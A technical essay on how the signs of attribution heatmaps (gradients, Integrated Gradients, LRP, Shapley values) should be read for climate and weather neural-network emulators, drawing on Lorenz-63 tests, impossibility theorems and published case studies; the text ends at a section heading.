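When inputs interact, there is no single correct way to divide the output among them. Higgs and colleagues therefore calculated the slopes directly from the equations and used those slopes to build three reference answers.

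| Reference | Calculation | Methods that it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Physical slope | Slope of the forecast with respect to each variable | Gradient |
| State-weighted slope | Slope × the variable's value | Input×Gradient and LRP |
| Path-averaged slope | Average slope on the path from the mean state × distance from the mean | Integrated Gradients and Shapley values |

They compared the references with heatmap scores at 500 states of the system. Each state has nine scores, one for the effect of each of the three inputs on each of the three outputs.

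A high score when comparing the gradient with the physical slope mainly shows that the network has learned the right physics. The same applies to comparing Input×Gradient with the state-weighted slope, because both use the same formula. The test is more informative about LRP, which calculates its scores differently.

LRP with the epsilon or gamma rule had a signed correlation of 0.95 with Input×Gradient, while alpha-1-beta-0 reached only 0.68. However, the researchers used gamma and alpha-1-beta-0 in just one layer and epsilon in the others, so gamma may not preserve signs when used throughout a network, particularly in a first layer that receives negative inputs.

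### Is sign a sharp measure or a coarse one?

Higgs and colleagues write that sign most sharply distinguishes the families of methods, but they also call sign agreement a coarse measure. These conclusions seem to conflict.

Sign agreement is the share of scores with the same sign as the reference, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference values. Magnitude correlation compares only the sizes. The table shows both measures for methods compared with the reference built for their own family and with one built for another.

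| Measure | Matched reference | Mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86 to 0.99 (without alpha-1-beta-0) | 0.19 to 0.33 |

In this comparison, size separates the families of methods better than sign does. A method that measures something different from the known answer can still get the sign right in about two-thirds of cases, and guessing would get about half right if positive and negative values were equally common.

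A different measure, signed correlation, supports the claim that sign separates the families. It accounts for both sign and size. By this measure, the gradient was almost uncorrelated with the Input×Gradient family, although the two looked similar when the researchers compared only magnitudes.

Four invented scores show how signs can mostly agree while the signed correlation is zero.

| Entry | Score from method A | Score from method B | Same sign? |
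|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +2 | Yes |
| 2 | −3 | +3 | No |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | Yes |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | Yes |

The signs agree in three of the four entries, and the correlation between magnitudes is 0.71. But the signed correlation is exactly zero, because the one disagreement involves large values and cancels the three agreements. The sign count doesn't reflect this because it gives every entry equal weight.

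The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Comparing signs as well as sizes is more informative than comparing sizes alone, but counting only the signs discards too much information about size. A researcher who reports that 70% of the signs in a heatmap match a reference should also report whether the mismatches are in the strongest regions.

### Do the equations fix the signs?

To explain why sign agreement stays fairly high for mismatched references, Higgs and colleagues say that the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each slope, so all three references share it. The equations do not support this explanation. Differentiating them gives the following slopes:

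| | With respect to x | With respect to y | With respect to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| dy/dt | 28 − z | −1 | −x |
| dz/dt | y | x | −8/3 |

Four of the eight non-zero slopes change sign as the system moves, because x and y are both positive on one lobe of the butterfly and negative on the other, and z repeatedly crosses 28.

These are slopes at a single instant, while the network forecasts 0.25 time units ahead, but a symmetry in the equations gives a similar result for the forecast. If x and y both change sign and z stays the same, the system follows a mirror-image path. Four of the nine slopes must therefore change sign between the two mirror-image states. These are the effects of x and y on the forecast of z, and the effects of z on the forecasts of x and y.

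The references can disagree even when the slope has a fixed sign, because the state-weighted reference multiplies the slope by the variable's value. For example, the slope of dx/dt with respect to y is +10 at both (5, 5, 20) and (−5, −5, 20), but y's contribution is +50 at the first state and −50 at the second. For dz/dt, the slope with respect to y changes from +5 at the first state to −5 at the second, while y's contribution is +25 at both.

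The sign rule from the linear model offers a better explanation. A slope and the same slope multiplied by the variable's value have the same sign whenever that value is positive. By symmetry, x and y are each positive about half the time over a long run, while z in its original units is always positive on the butterfly. If each variable counts equally, the expected agreement is

(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 2/3

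Two-thirds is within the reported range of 0.65 to 0.76, and it does not require any slope to have a fixed sign. Leaving out the smallest quarter of the values would change this figure somewhat, and the path-averaged reference needs a separate calculation.

Climate anomalies can be positive or negative, whereas z in the Lorenz test is always positive. If z were measured from its average, it would be negative roughly half the time, and the expected agreement between the signs of the contribution and the slope would fall to about one-half. On a map of anomalies, the sign of a contribution may therefore be an even less reliable guide to the sign of the slope than it was in the Lorenz test.

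### Good forecasts with the wrong slopes

The Lorenz emulator's heatmaps matched the physical references least well where its forecasts were best. Small differences between starting states hardly grow on the stable parts of the lobes, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast accurately. They grow quickly between the lobes, which makes forecasting harder, but the network had learned the slopes there better.

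Higgs and colleagues measured this with the ratio between the growth of small differences in the directions where they grow most and least. As the ratio rose, disagreement with the matched reference fell for six of the seven methods, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast errors rose slightly, with a correlation of 0.23.

In the ocean test, by contrast, the network made better predictions than the linear regression and also had better heatmaps, scoring 0.8 against 0.55. But that test compared two models across all maps, whereas the Lorenz result compares different states within one model. A more accurate emulator may have better heatmaps overall even if its most accurate forecasts don't have the most reliable heatmaps.

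Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 "a best case" because its equations are fully known and a researcher can explore all of its behaviour. Physical models of the real atmosphere can also provide slopes for comparison, but those models are approximate. Results so far are mixed. For the cyclone Xynthia, an AI weather model and a physical model both identified the same narrow band of moisture as the main influence on the storm's growth. In another comparison, Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast overestimated sensitivity to moisture roughly tenfold.

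Both comparisons concern slopes rather than attributions. The ocean test had hundreds of correlated cells without interactions, while the Lorenz test included interactions among only three variables. A full climate emulator has interactions and many thousands of correlated inputs, and none of these tests checked the signs of such an emulator's attributions against a known answer.

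## Would raising a positively attributed input raise the output?

Raising a positively attributed input does not necessarily raise the output, even if every input is positive. An attribution covers the whole distance from the baseline to the input, but the effect of raising the input depends on what the function does beyond that point. If the function is nonlinear, the attribution and this effect can have different signs.

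Take a single input, a baseline of zero and the function

f(x) = 4x − x²

which climbs to 4 at x = 2 and then falls. Crop yields behave roughly like this, since warmth helps up to an optimum and does harm beyond it. At x = 3 the output is 12 − 9 = 3, and at the baseline it is 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope, 4 − 2x, between 0 and 3. The average is 1, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives a score of +3. The Shapley value is also +3, because with only one input it is simply f(3) − f(0). But the slope at x = 3 is 4 − 6 = −2, and raising x to 3.1 lowers the output to 2.79.

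Raising the input from 0 to 3 increases the output, but raising it further to 3.1 decreases the output.

Input×Gradient gives 3 × (−2) = −6. Its sign matches the effect of raising x, but its size is not a share of the output, which is only 3 above the baseline. In any network, dividing an Input×Gradient score by a nonzero input gives the slope at that input. Here, dividing the Integrated Gradients score by the input gives +1, the average slope between the baseline and the input.

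### Two models with the same heatmap

The function g(x) = x also gives 0 at the baseline and 3 at x = 3, so its attribution is +3 too. But raising x raises its output. Someone who knows only the input, the output and the score cannot tell which of the two functions was used.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. One is completeness, in a slightly more general form: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over a set of baselines. The other is linearity. It applies to models that add up separate functions of single inputs,

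f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

and requires each input's score to depend only on its own function. For such a model, the two properties leave only one possible answer:

Aᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − (average of fᵢ over the baselines)

The formula depends on the value of fᵢ at the input and its average value over the baselines, but not on whether fᵢ is rising or falling at the input. The proof therefore bends fᵢ near xᵢ so that it falls instead of rising, and adjusts fᵢ elsewhere to keep the average the same. The heatmap doesn't change in any cell, but a small increase in xᵢ now lowers the output.

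Suppose a reader sees the score of +3 and must decide whether raising x would raise the output. Under any rule, even a random one, the reader answers "yes" with some probability p. The reader is then correct with probability p for g and 1 − p for 4x − x². Averaged over the two functions, the reader is right half the time, the same as with a coin toss. In this sense, the scores "can provably fail to improve on random guessing".

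The argument requires a class of models rich enough to contain both functions, and neural networks easily meet this condition. It also requires baselines outside the range of changes in question, because otherwise the average could not be adjusted. The same construction works for other questions. For example, replacing the bend with a flat stretch gives a model whose output does not respond to small changes in an input, even though that input still receives a large score.

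This is a worst-case result. For any rule there are two models that defeat it, but emulators aren't trained to do that. To get an idea of how often the sign might mislead in less contrived cases, suppose fᵢ has two straight segments between the baseline and the input, with slopes drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. If the segments are equally long, the attribution and the final slope have opposite signs when the first segment is steeper than the second and slopes in the opposite direction, which happens a quarter of the time. If the input is only just past the bend, the attribution depends almost entirely on the first segment, and the signs disagree about half the time.

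Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to define the question precisely before choosing a method. They conclude that once the question is defined, repeatedly running the model can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

### What the theorem leaves open

Linear models escape the theorem because their slopes are the same everywhere, so the sign rule still gives the direction of the response.

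This limitation does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. By definition, its sign shows whether an infinitesimal increase in the input would raise the output, but a larger increase can have the opposite effect. At x = 1.5, the function 4x − x² has an output of 3.75 and a slope of +1. Raising x by 0.5 raises the output to 4, raising it by 1 returns the output to 3.75, and raising it by 1.5 lowers the output to 3.

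A researcher can also raise the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries of this kind can answer questions that complete and linear attributions cannot. Emulators are fast enough to do this for a few regions. Testing every cell separately in a map like the four-baseline study's would take 10,512 runs for each size of change, one per cell, whereas a single backward pass gives all the slopes. It therefore makes sense to use the gradient to find candidate regions and then rerun the emulator with those regions warmer or colder.

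Attributions have a more predictable sign if the output only moves in one direction. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defines a property called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as any input moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives a short proof that Integrated Gradients has this property. In such a function, the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the slopes along the path never have opposite signs, so their product cannot be negative. Shapley values measured from a single baseline also have the property, because adding an input to a subset moves it from its baseline value to its actual value, which cannot lower the output.

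A positive score does not guarantee that the function rises all the way from the baseline to the input. The score for 4x − x² at x = 3 is +3, even though the function falls between 2 and 3. A function that does rise all the way to the input can still fall beyond it. For example, 4x − x² rises from the baseline of 0 to x = 1.5, but it falls after x = 2.

For a cold cell, the stretch runs downwards from zero, so the condition means that cooling the cell never lowers the output. The cell's score then cannot be negative, but warming the cell slightly towards normal can only lower the output or leave it unchanged. Checking the condition also requires knowing how the output behaves everywhere between the baseline and the input, and a researcher who knows that hardly needs the score's sign.

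### Would different axioms help?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual requirements for attribution methods are too restrictive. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity and give a score of zero to any input the model never uses. For a smooth function, any such method gives the Input×Gradient score, measured from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on how much the function curves. They suspect that these methods also share the known faults of Input×Gradient, such as its tendency to highlight edges.

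The remainder can be larger than the score it corrects. For 4x − x² at x = 3, Input×Gradient gives −6 and the remainder is +9, so Integrated Gradients gives +3. Two methods can therefore share the same axioms with Input×Gradient and still give the opposite sign, unless the model is close to linear all the way from the baseline to the input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and drop completeness. They first choose scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build other models by adding these functions together. In their introductory example with two inputs, an input's score is the model's output at that input's value, averaged over all values of the other input.

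The theorem doesn't apply to such a method without completeness, but the difficulty remains because the score is still the height of a curve at one point. For example, the function 4x − x² has the same height at x = 1, where it is rising, as at x = 3, where it is falling. A score that doesn't depend on the slope therefore can't show whether raising the input would raise the output, whatever axioms the method uses to divide up the output.

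### The model's response and the climate's

Even a correct slope describes only how the emulator responds. The climate may respond differently, because an emulator can use a region's temperature to correct for something else.

Imagine a network that has to estimate a global warming signal, s, from two cells. Cell a records the signal plus a natural fluctuation n, such as El Niño. Cell b records the same fluctuation but only half the signal:

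a = s + n

b = 0.5s + n

The network can remove the fluctuation by computing

2a − 2b = (2s + 2n) − (s + 2n) = s

This estimate is perfect, but its slope with respect to b is negative even though b warms along with the globe.

| Cell | Slope in the network | Average warming of the cell per degree of s |
|---|---|---|
| a | +2 | +1 |
| b | −2 | +0.5 |

Warmth at b goes with a warmer globe. With a baseline of zeros, however, b is blue on the heatmap whenever it is warm, so a reader might conclude the opposite. The slope is also a poor guide to what would happen if b actually warmed, because an El Niño that adds one degree to b also adds one degree to a, and the network's output changes by 2 − 2 = 0.

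If b contained none of the signal, so that b = n, the best formula would be a − b. Cell b would then have a slope of −1 even though it has no statistical association with s. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods that give suppressors non-zero scores, including gradients, LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It credits Wilming and colleagues with the proof for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

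The article treats these scores as a failure of the methods because they assign importance to variables unrelated to the target. That criticism is fair if the purpose is to find regions linked to global warming. But a score of zero for b would be wrong as a description of the network, which uses b and would make worse predictions without it.

Neighbouring cells with almost identical temperatures, a and b, cause a similar problem without any suppressor. The formulas f = a and f = 3a − 2b make nearly the same predictions, but the second has a slope of −2 with respect to b. Warming b alone is a poor test because it creates a sharp temperature step between neighbouring cells, which is rare in the training data. Warming both cells together is a better test because both formulas then give +1 per degree. For small changes, adding up the slopes across a patch gives the same result as warming the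 whole patch evenly.

### Comparisons with physical models

Some physical models have an adjoint, a companion program that can provide slopes to check an AI model against. It works backwards through a linearised version of the physical model to calculate how one feature of the forecast would respond to a small change in each starting value. Adjoints are difficult to build, and their slopes become less useful as the forecast gets longer and the effects of small changes stop being proportional to the size of those changes.

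In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) used an adjoint to calculate how small changes in the starting values would affect the kinetic energy of cyclone Xynthia's wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. They compared gradients from SFNO, an AI weather model, with earlier results from the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical model. Red on their maps means that a small increase in the starting value would strengthen the wind, and blue means that a small decrease would.

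Both models gave positive slopes for a narrow filament of moisture, about 40 kilometres wide in the physical model, within an atmospheric river. In the adjoint's map, negative slopes flanked the filament. Adding moisture inside the filament would therefore strengthen the storm, while adding it just outside would weaken it, because the storm's strength depended on the contrast between moist and drier air. Averaging the map over the whole atmospheric river could hide this difference.

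The researchers also tested changes of a realistic size. When they adjusted the starting conditions in the direction of SFNO's slopes, which included adding moisture, the storm's winds strengthened. Reversing the adjustment had almost the opposite effect. Kinetic energy changed by 5 to 25 m²/s² after 12 hours and by 15 to 50 m²/s² after 36 hours. So for this storm, the slopes correctly predicted SFNO's response to more than infinitesimal changes.

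It is less certain how well these slopes describe the real atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison of SFNO with the adjoint "purely qualitative" because the two models used different starting data, grids and variables. SFNO's largest slopes were generally smaller than the adjoint's. It also had positive slopes high in the atmosphere, for which the researchers knew of no physical explanation. The strongest slopes were for geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces. They formed a wave pattern that moved westward as the forecast got longer, so the sign at a fixed place can depend on the forecast length.

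Other AI models have done less well. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) examined GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks. It assessed whether the models' slopes were good enough for data assimilation, in which forecasters adjust a model's starting state to fit new observations. A slope with the wrong sign would make that adjustment in the wrong direction. A 2026 paper by the same three researchers reports fundamental limitations in such slopes. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that AI weather models can respond in unphysical ways.

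Chen, Zhan and colleagues point out that comparisons between different systems cannot show whether a mismatch comes from the network's slopes or from differences in resolution, variables or starting data. They therefore built a test in which the networks and the adjoint had the same physics, using a simulated layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. Four networks learned to predict the fluid's temperature and velocity from the same 50 simulations. The researchers then compared the networks' slopes with the adjoint's in 20 new simulations, using the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead as the target.

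| Network | Rank for forecast accuracy | Error in the slopes | Similarity to the adjoint's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | Close to 2 | About 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | About 1.4 | About 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | Close to 2 | About 0.3 |

The error is relative to the size of the adjoint's slopes, so a blank map would score 1. Three of the four networks did worse than that on average. Similarity runs from −1 for a reversed pattern to 1 for an identical one. By the rough conversion used for the ocean test, a similarity of 0.8 would mean that about 80% of the signs match, and 0.3 would mean about 60%, which is not much better than chance.

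All four networks forecast the flow well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. The Swin Transformer was the second most accurate, but its slopes were no closer to the adjoint's than those of the least accurate network. Its slopes formed scattered patches of both signs where the adjoint's formed a continuous band of mostly one sign. Higgs and colleagues found a similar gap between forecast skill and physical realism in their Lorenz-63 emulator.

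Chen and colleagues also changed the starting conditions by finite amounts and reran the networks. Each network responded much as its own slopes had predicted, so the slopes described the networks accurately, and the errors were in what the networks had learned about the fluid. Rerunning a model can confirm that a slope is right for the model, but it cannot reveal errors in what the model has learned.

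Most climate questions have no matching adjoint. Chen and colleagues had none for CTEFNet, a network that predicts the Niño3.4 index from the previous 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere variables. They calculated slopes for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021. They then changed the sea surface temperature and wind stress together, following the observed anomaly patterns, in the eastern tropical Pacific, the North Tropical Atlantic and the tropical Indian Ocean. The network's predictions changed by about as much as the slopes implied.

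The slopes for sea surface temperature were positive in the eastern tropical Pacific and negative in the North Tropical Atlantic, so a cooler Atlantic raised the predicted index. Climate scientists have described a mechanism in which cooling there suppresses tropical convection and weakens the Pacific trade winds, which lets warm water build up farther east. This agreement makes the negative sign more credible, but the researchers describe it as consistency with known dynamics "rather than direct validation". A network trained on correlated fields could still get the Atlantic sign right for the wrong reason, for example by using the Atlantic's temperature to correct for something elsewhere.

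## What happens to signs when heatmaps are averaged?

A heatmap explains one prediction. Climate scientists usually want to know what a network relies on in general, so they average heatmaps over many years into a composite. Averaging can erase a region from the composite even if that region matters every year.

Suppose a cell has a slope of 2 and a baseline of zero. It contributes +2 in a warm year, when its anomaly is +1, and −2 in a cold year, when its anomaly is −1. The mean attribution is 0, so the cell is blank in the composite even though it moved the output by 2 in both years. The mean absolute attribution and the mean sensitivity are both 2.

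In a linear model, the mean attribution of cell i is

wᵢ × (mean of xᵢ)

Anomalies average zero over the years that define the long-term average, so a composite over those years is zero everywhere, whatever the slopes. In more recent years, most places are warmer than their long-term average, so cells with a trend stand out in the composite. For example, suppose two cells both have a slope of 2, but one swings between +2 and −2 while the other stays at +0.3. Their mean attributions are 0 and +0.6, even though the swinging cell moved the output up or down by 4 every year.

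### What each average answers

Completeness still holds after averaging, because the mean attributions add up to the mean output minus the output at the baseline. A signed composite therefore shows which cells made the average prediction differ from the baseline prediction. Zero is the correct value for the cell with one warm and one cold year, because its contributions to the average cancel.

The mean absolute attribution measures how far the cell typically moved the output, in either direction. The mean sensitivity shows whether a little more warmth would have raised or lowered the output, on average over the years.

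The table compares the three averages for four kinds of cell, each with one warm year (+1) and one cold year (−1).

| How the network uses the cell | Slope when warm | Slope when cold | Mean attribution | Mean absolute attribution | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth raises the output | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Warmth lowers the output | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Any departure from normal raises the output | +2 | −2 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
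| The network ignores the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean absolute attribution only separates the ignored cell from the rest. The mean attribution and the mean sensitivity together distinguish all four cells, but both can fail when cells interact. If the slope is +2 or −2 depending on the temperature elsewhere, and that temperature is unrelated to the cell's own, both averages are zero and only the mean absolute attribution shows the cell's influence.

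### What the remedies cost

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents cancellation but loses the direction, as Higgs and colleagues also warn. It also keeps noise that a signed average would remove. If the scores at an irrelevant cell alternate between +0.5 and −0.5, their mean absolute value is 0.5, so that cell ranks above one that contributes +0.4 every year.

Some researchers take the absolute values of gradients. *Transferability and explainability of deep learning emulators for regional climate model projections* (2023) does this to show the relevance of the inputs "regardless of their sign". The case for this is weaker than the case for taking absolute attributions. In a linear model the slopes never cancel, so a signed average would have kept the direction without losing anything.

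Another remedy is to average the positive and negative scores separately, as Xu and colleagues did for their ocean emulator. For the cell with a slope of 2, the positive part averages +1 over the two years and the negative part averages −1. The two maps show that the cell matters and that its effect varies. But a cell with a slope of −2 gives the same pair of values, so the maps don't show whether warmth or cold raised the output.

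Grouping the years by the sign of the input shows the sign of a cell's slope. With a slope of 2, the cell averages +2 in warm years and −2 in cold years, and with a slope of −2 the signs swap. But a map has thousands of cells, and they are not all warm in the same years. If a researcher groups the years separately for each cell, neighbouring cells show averages over different sets of years, and the scores no longer add up to the mean output of any group. Grouping by an index such as Niño3.4 keeps each year's map whole, but it only helps at cells that vary with the index. Each group also contains fewer years, so its average is noisier.

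A simpler option is to show the mean input beside the mean heatmap. If a cell is blank in the heatmap and its mean anomaly is close to zero, the reader can tell that contributions may have cancelled. In a linear model, dividing the mean attribution by the mean anomaly also recovers the slope, provided the mean anomaly isn't zero. In a nonlinear model, the result can be meaningless. Suppose a cell contributes 2x when warm and −x when cold, and the record has one year at +1 and two at −1. The contributions are +2, +1 and +1, with a mean of 4/3, and the mean anomaly is −1/3. Dividing the mean contribution by the mean anomaly gives −4, although the actual slopes are 2 when warm and −1 when cold.

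Researchers can also group the years by the sign of the output. The table shows the two-cell model f = 2a − 3b in four equally common years.

| a | b | Output | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +5 | +2 | +3 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | −3 |
| −1 | +1 | −5 | −2 | −3 |

The average of b is +3 in the two years with a positive output and −3 in the two years with a negative output. The average of a is 0 in both groups. Grouping therefore makes b, which decides the sign of the output, visible in the averages, but a still doesn't show up.

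Readers can also learn little about the slopes from the colours. When the inputs of a linear model vary independently around zero, no cell can have a negative mean contribution in the years with a positive output, because selecting those years favours positive contributions. The composite for positive outputs is therefore red or blank everywhere, whether warmth raises or lowers the output. Reporting the mean input for each group alongside the composite solves this part of the problem. In the years with a positive output, b has a mean anomaly of −1, and dividing its mean contribution of +3 by −1 gives its slope of −3.

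### The winter North Atlantic Oscillation

*CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* combines two of these remedies. Its network predicts the NAO index from maps of sea surface temperature anomalies one, two and three months earlier. The researchers selected nine positive-index years and nine negative-index years that the network had predicted well, and made a composite for each group.

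But each score in these composites is the absolute gradient times the absolute anomaly. The study calls this product the cell's "contribution to the predicted NAO index", although it can never be negative. The maps show where a large anomaly coincided with a large gradient. In both groups, the equatorial Pacific and parts of the North Pacific and North Atlantic stand out. Scores are low in the Indian Ocean, except in an area off Sumatra, mainly in the positive years.

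The maps cannot show whether the network learned the expected link between the Pacific and the index. Earlier research associates El Niño with a positive index in early winter and La Niña with a negative one. A network that had learned this link would highlight the Pacific in both groups, but so would one that had learned the reverse and relied on other regions to correct its forecasts. Showing signed composites for the same two groups beside the mean temperature anomalies could have distinguished these cases.

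Absolute values may also hide disagreement between networks. The researchers trained a separate network for each year without that year's data, so each composite combines heatmaps from nine networks. If five networks had positive slopes at a cell and four had negative ones, the cell could still get a high score.

Scores were generally weaker in the negative years, particularly over the tropical Pacific. The study suggests that the network responded less strongly in those years, but smaller anomalies would also weaken the scores. The positive group includes 2015, which had an exceptionally strong El Niño, so large anomalies may account for part of the difference. Averaging the gradients and the anomalies separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

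A blank area on these maps is also weak evidence that the network ignored that region. The researchers coloured a cell only if its mean score was significantly above the 90th percentile of the scores on that month's map. Most cells would therefore be blank even if the network used the whole ocean.

### Ranking the predictors of extreme heat

Absolute values are easier to justify when the aim is to rank whole variables. In *Global extreme heat forecasting using neural weather models*, Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues (2022) trained networks to forecast temperature anomalies around the world up to 28 days ahead. To find out which of the many input variables were useful, they computed Integrated Gradients for summer forecasts over land from 2015 to 2019. The baseline was an artificial input chosen to produce a forecast close to the long-term average.

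For each variable, the absolute contributions were averaged over all grid cells and dates. Taking absolute values before combining the contributions kept positive and negative ones from cancelling.

The recent temperature anomaly was the most important input in every case. Soil moisture below a depth of 7 centimetres became more important at longer lead times and mattered much more for extreme heat than for temperature forecasts in general. This fits research suggesting that land and atmosphere affect each other more strongly in extreme conditions.

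However, the ranking doesn't show that dry soil made the forecasts hotter. Other studies have linked unusually dry soil to heat waves, but a network that treated wet soil as a sign of heat could give soil moisture the same score. Averaging the signed contributions separately for dry and wet soil would test whether dry soil raised the forecast temperatures.

Absolute scores can also exaggerate the importance of overlapping inputs. The network receives both the temperature and its standardised anomaly, which carry much of the same information. If one contributed +5 and the other −4.8, both would rank highly by absolute score, although their signed contributions would raise the forecast by only 0.2 in total.

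### Composites from networks that date maps

Scores cannot cancel in an average if none of them are negative. The study that compared the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols used LRP with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which gives no negative scores, to explain how a network dated temperature maps. For each of four periods of about 40 years, it averaged the heatmaps of all maps that the network had dated to within two years. The researchers then hid scores below a threshold obtained from networks trained on maps with shuffled dates. Because of the rule, the composites left out all evidence against the predicted decade.

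Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, repeated the dating task and made similar composites with ten explanation methods, most of which give scores of both signs. They placed the mean temperature map for each period above the heatmaps. They expressed temperatures as differences from the average over the whole simulation, which runs from 1920 to 2080, so most cells are negative in the early periods and positive in the late ones. Splitting the record into periods therefore roughly groups the inputs by sign here too.

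In signed composites of this kind, the target also changes from map to map. Each heatmap explains the decade that the network chose, and a 40-year period covers about four decades. The same temperature at a cell can be evidence for the 1950s and against the 1920s, so a blank patch may mean that its cells' contributions to different targets cancelled.

Scaling heatmaps before averaging them can reverse the sign of a cell's mean score. To make methods comparable, Bommer and colleagues divide the positive scores in a heatmap by its highest score and the negative scores by the absolute value of its lowest. This preserves the sign of every score in a single heatmap. Suppose, however, that a cell scores +2 in a heatmap whose highest score is +4, and −1 in another whose lowest score is −1. The mean of the original scores is +0.5. After scaling, the scores are +0.5 and −1, and their mean is −0.25.

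Averaging across methods is risky too. For a map from the year 2068, Deep SHAP and LRP with the z rule gave opposite signs in some areas, so averaging the two could make those areas look unimportant.

### Do evaluation metrics keep the sign?

Researchers often choose a method by its average score on evaluation metrics, and these metrics can also discard signs. Bommer and colleagues used ten metrics, two for each of five properties. The table shows how the metrics' formulas treat negative attribution values.

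| Property | What the metrics measure | Treatment of negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How much the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly | A change of sign counts as a change in the heatmap |
| Faithfulness (ROAD) | Whether masking the highest-scoring cells changes the predicted decade | Strongly negative cells come last |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Whether the scores of masked cells match the change in output | The sign counts |
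| Complexity | Whether a few cells have most of the total score | The formulas need non-negative scores |
| Localisation | Whether the highest-scoring cells lie in a chosen region | Strongly negative cells do not count |
| Randomisation | Whether the heatmap changes with the network's weights or the target | A reversed heatmap counts as very different |

The two complexity metrics only make sense with absolute values. One calculates an entropy, which requires the logarithm of each cell's share of the total, and a negative share has no real logarithm. The other divides by the sum of the scores, which is zero for a heatmap with scores of +2 and −2.

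For the other eight, taking absolute values is a choice that could change the ranking of methods. Bommer and colleagues list the scaling that preserves signs among their settings but don't mention absolute values. For unlisted settings, they used the defaults of Quantus, the software library that supplied the metrics, so a reader has to check those defaults to know whether the metrics ranked signed or absolute scores.

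The localisation test used the North Atlantic, which has a patch of cooling water. In the simpler of the two networks, alpha-1-beta-0 did best, and Bommer and colleagues conclude that showing only positive scores makes the region more distinct. But if the metric ranked signed scores, a method that correctly gave the region strongly negative scores would have done badly.

Faithfulness Correlation does use the sign, and it gave gradient methods negative results. Bommer and colleagues explain that a gradient's result depends on whether masking raises or lowers the input. Their masking values lay between 0 and 1, while the standardised temperatures averaged about 0, so masking warmed a typical cell by half a standard deviation. In a linear model, this warming changes the output by half the slope. But the metric subtracts the masked output from the original, so it compares the gradient with minus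 half the slope. A perfectly accurate gradient would therefore get a negative correlation, and masking values between −1 and 0 would make it positive.

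## What can a check across sign combinations establish?

Checking every combination of positive and negative values can show which reading fits a heatmap, provided the researcher also changes the inputs and reruns the network. Xu and colleagues tried the combinations on their emulator of the North Atlantic and concluded that positive areas of a heatmap raise the output and negative areas lower it. That reading suits three of their four methods, but it follows largely from how those methods work, so the check adds little evidence.

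### The North Atlantic emulator

Xu and colleagues took their training data from the last 800 years of a pre-industrial simulation run with the physical climate model CESM2. Outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, stay fixed in this simulation, so temperatures vary only through natural fluctuations. The researchers replaced each monthly map of sea surface temperature with a 12-month moving average, which removes the seasons and leaves the slower changes from year to year.

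Their network is a DenseNet, a convolutional network whose layers reuse the outputs of earlier layers. It takes 36 consecutive monthly maps, each with 70 by 125 cells, and returns one map for one, six or nine months ahead. That makes 315,000 input values, including land cells. The network has about 606,000 weights, and the researchers trained it on 1,280 samples.

For each explanation, the researchers chose one cell of the output map as the scalar target and got 36 heatmaps, one per input month. They compared Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftShap, which averages DeepLIFT scores over a set of baselines. The last three methods need a baseline, and the researchers used zeros for each. They then used DeepLIFT for the rest of the study.

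The heatmaps highlighted only a small neighbourhood around the target cell. For ocean cells, the latest month mattered most, and earlier months gained influence as the lead time grew. This pattern over the months was almost the same at every ocean location tested.

The moving average probably explains part of this. The map one month ahead shares 11 of its 12 months of data with the latest input map, so the network can predict well by copying the latest value at the same cell. The overlap falls to six months for the six-month forecast and three for the nine-month forecast, so copying works less well.

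The overlap also makes the signs harder to test. If the network mostly copies the latest temperature, warm cells get positive attributions and cold cells get negative ones. A map that coloured warm water red and cold water blue would look much like a correct heatmap. The two maps would differ in sign only at cells whose input and attribution have opposite signs, and such cells may be rare in this emulator.

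### What the four combinations showed

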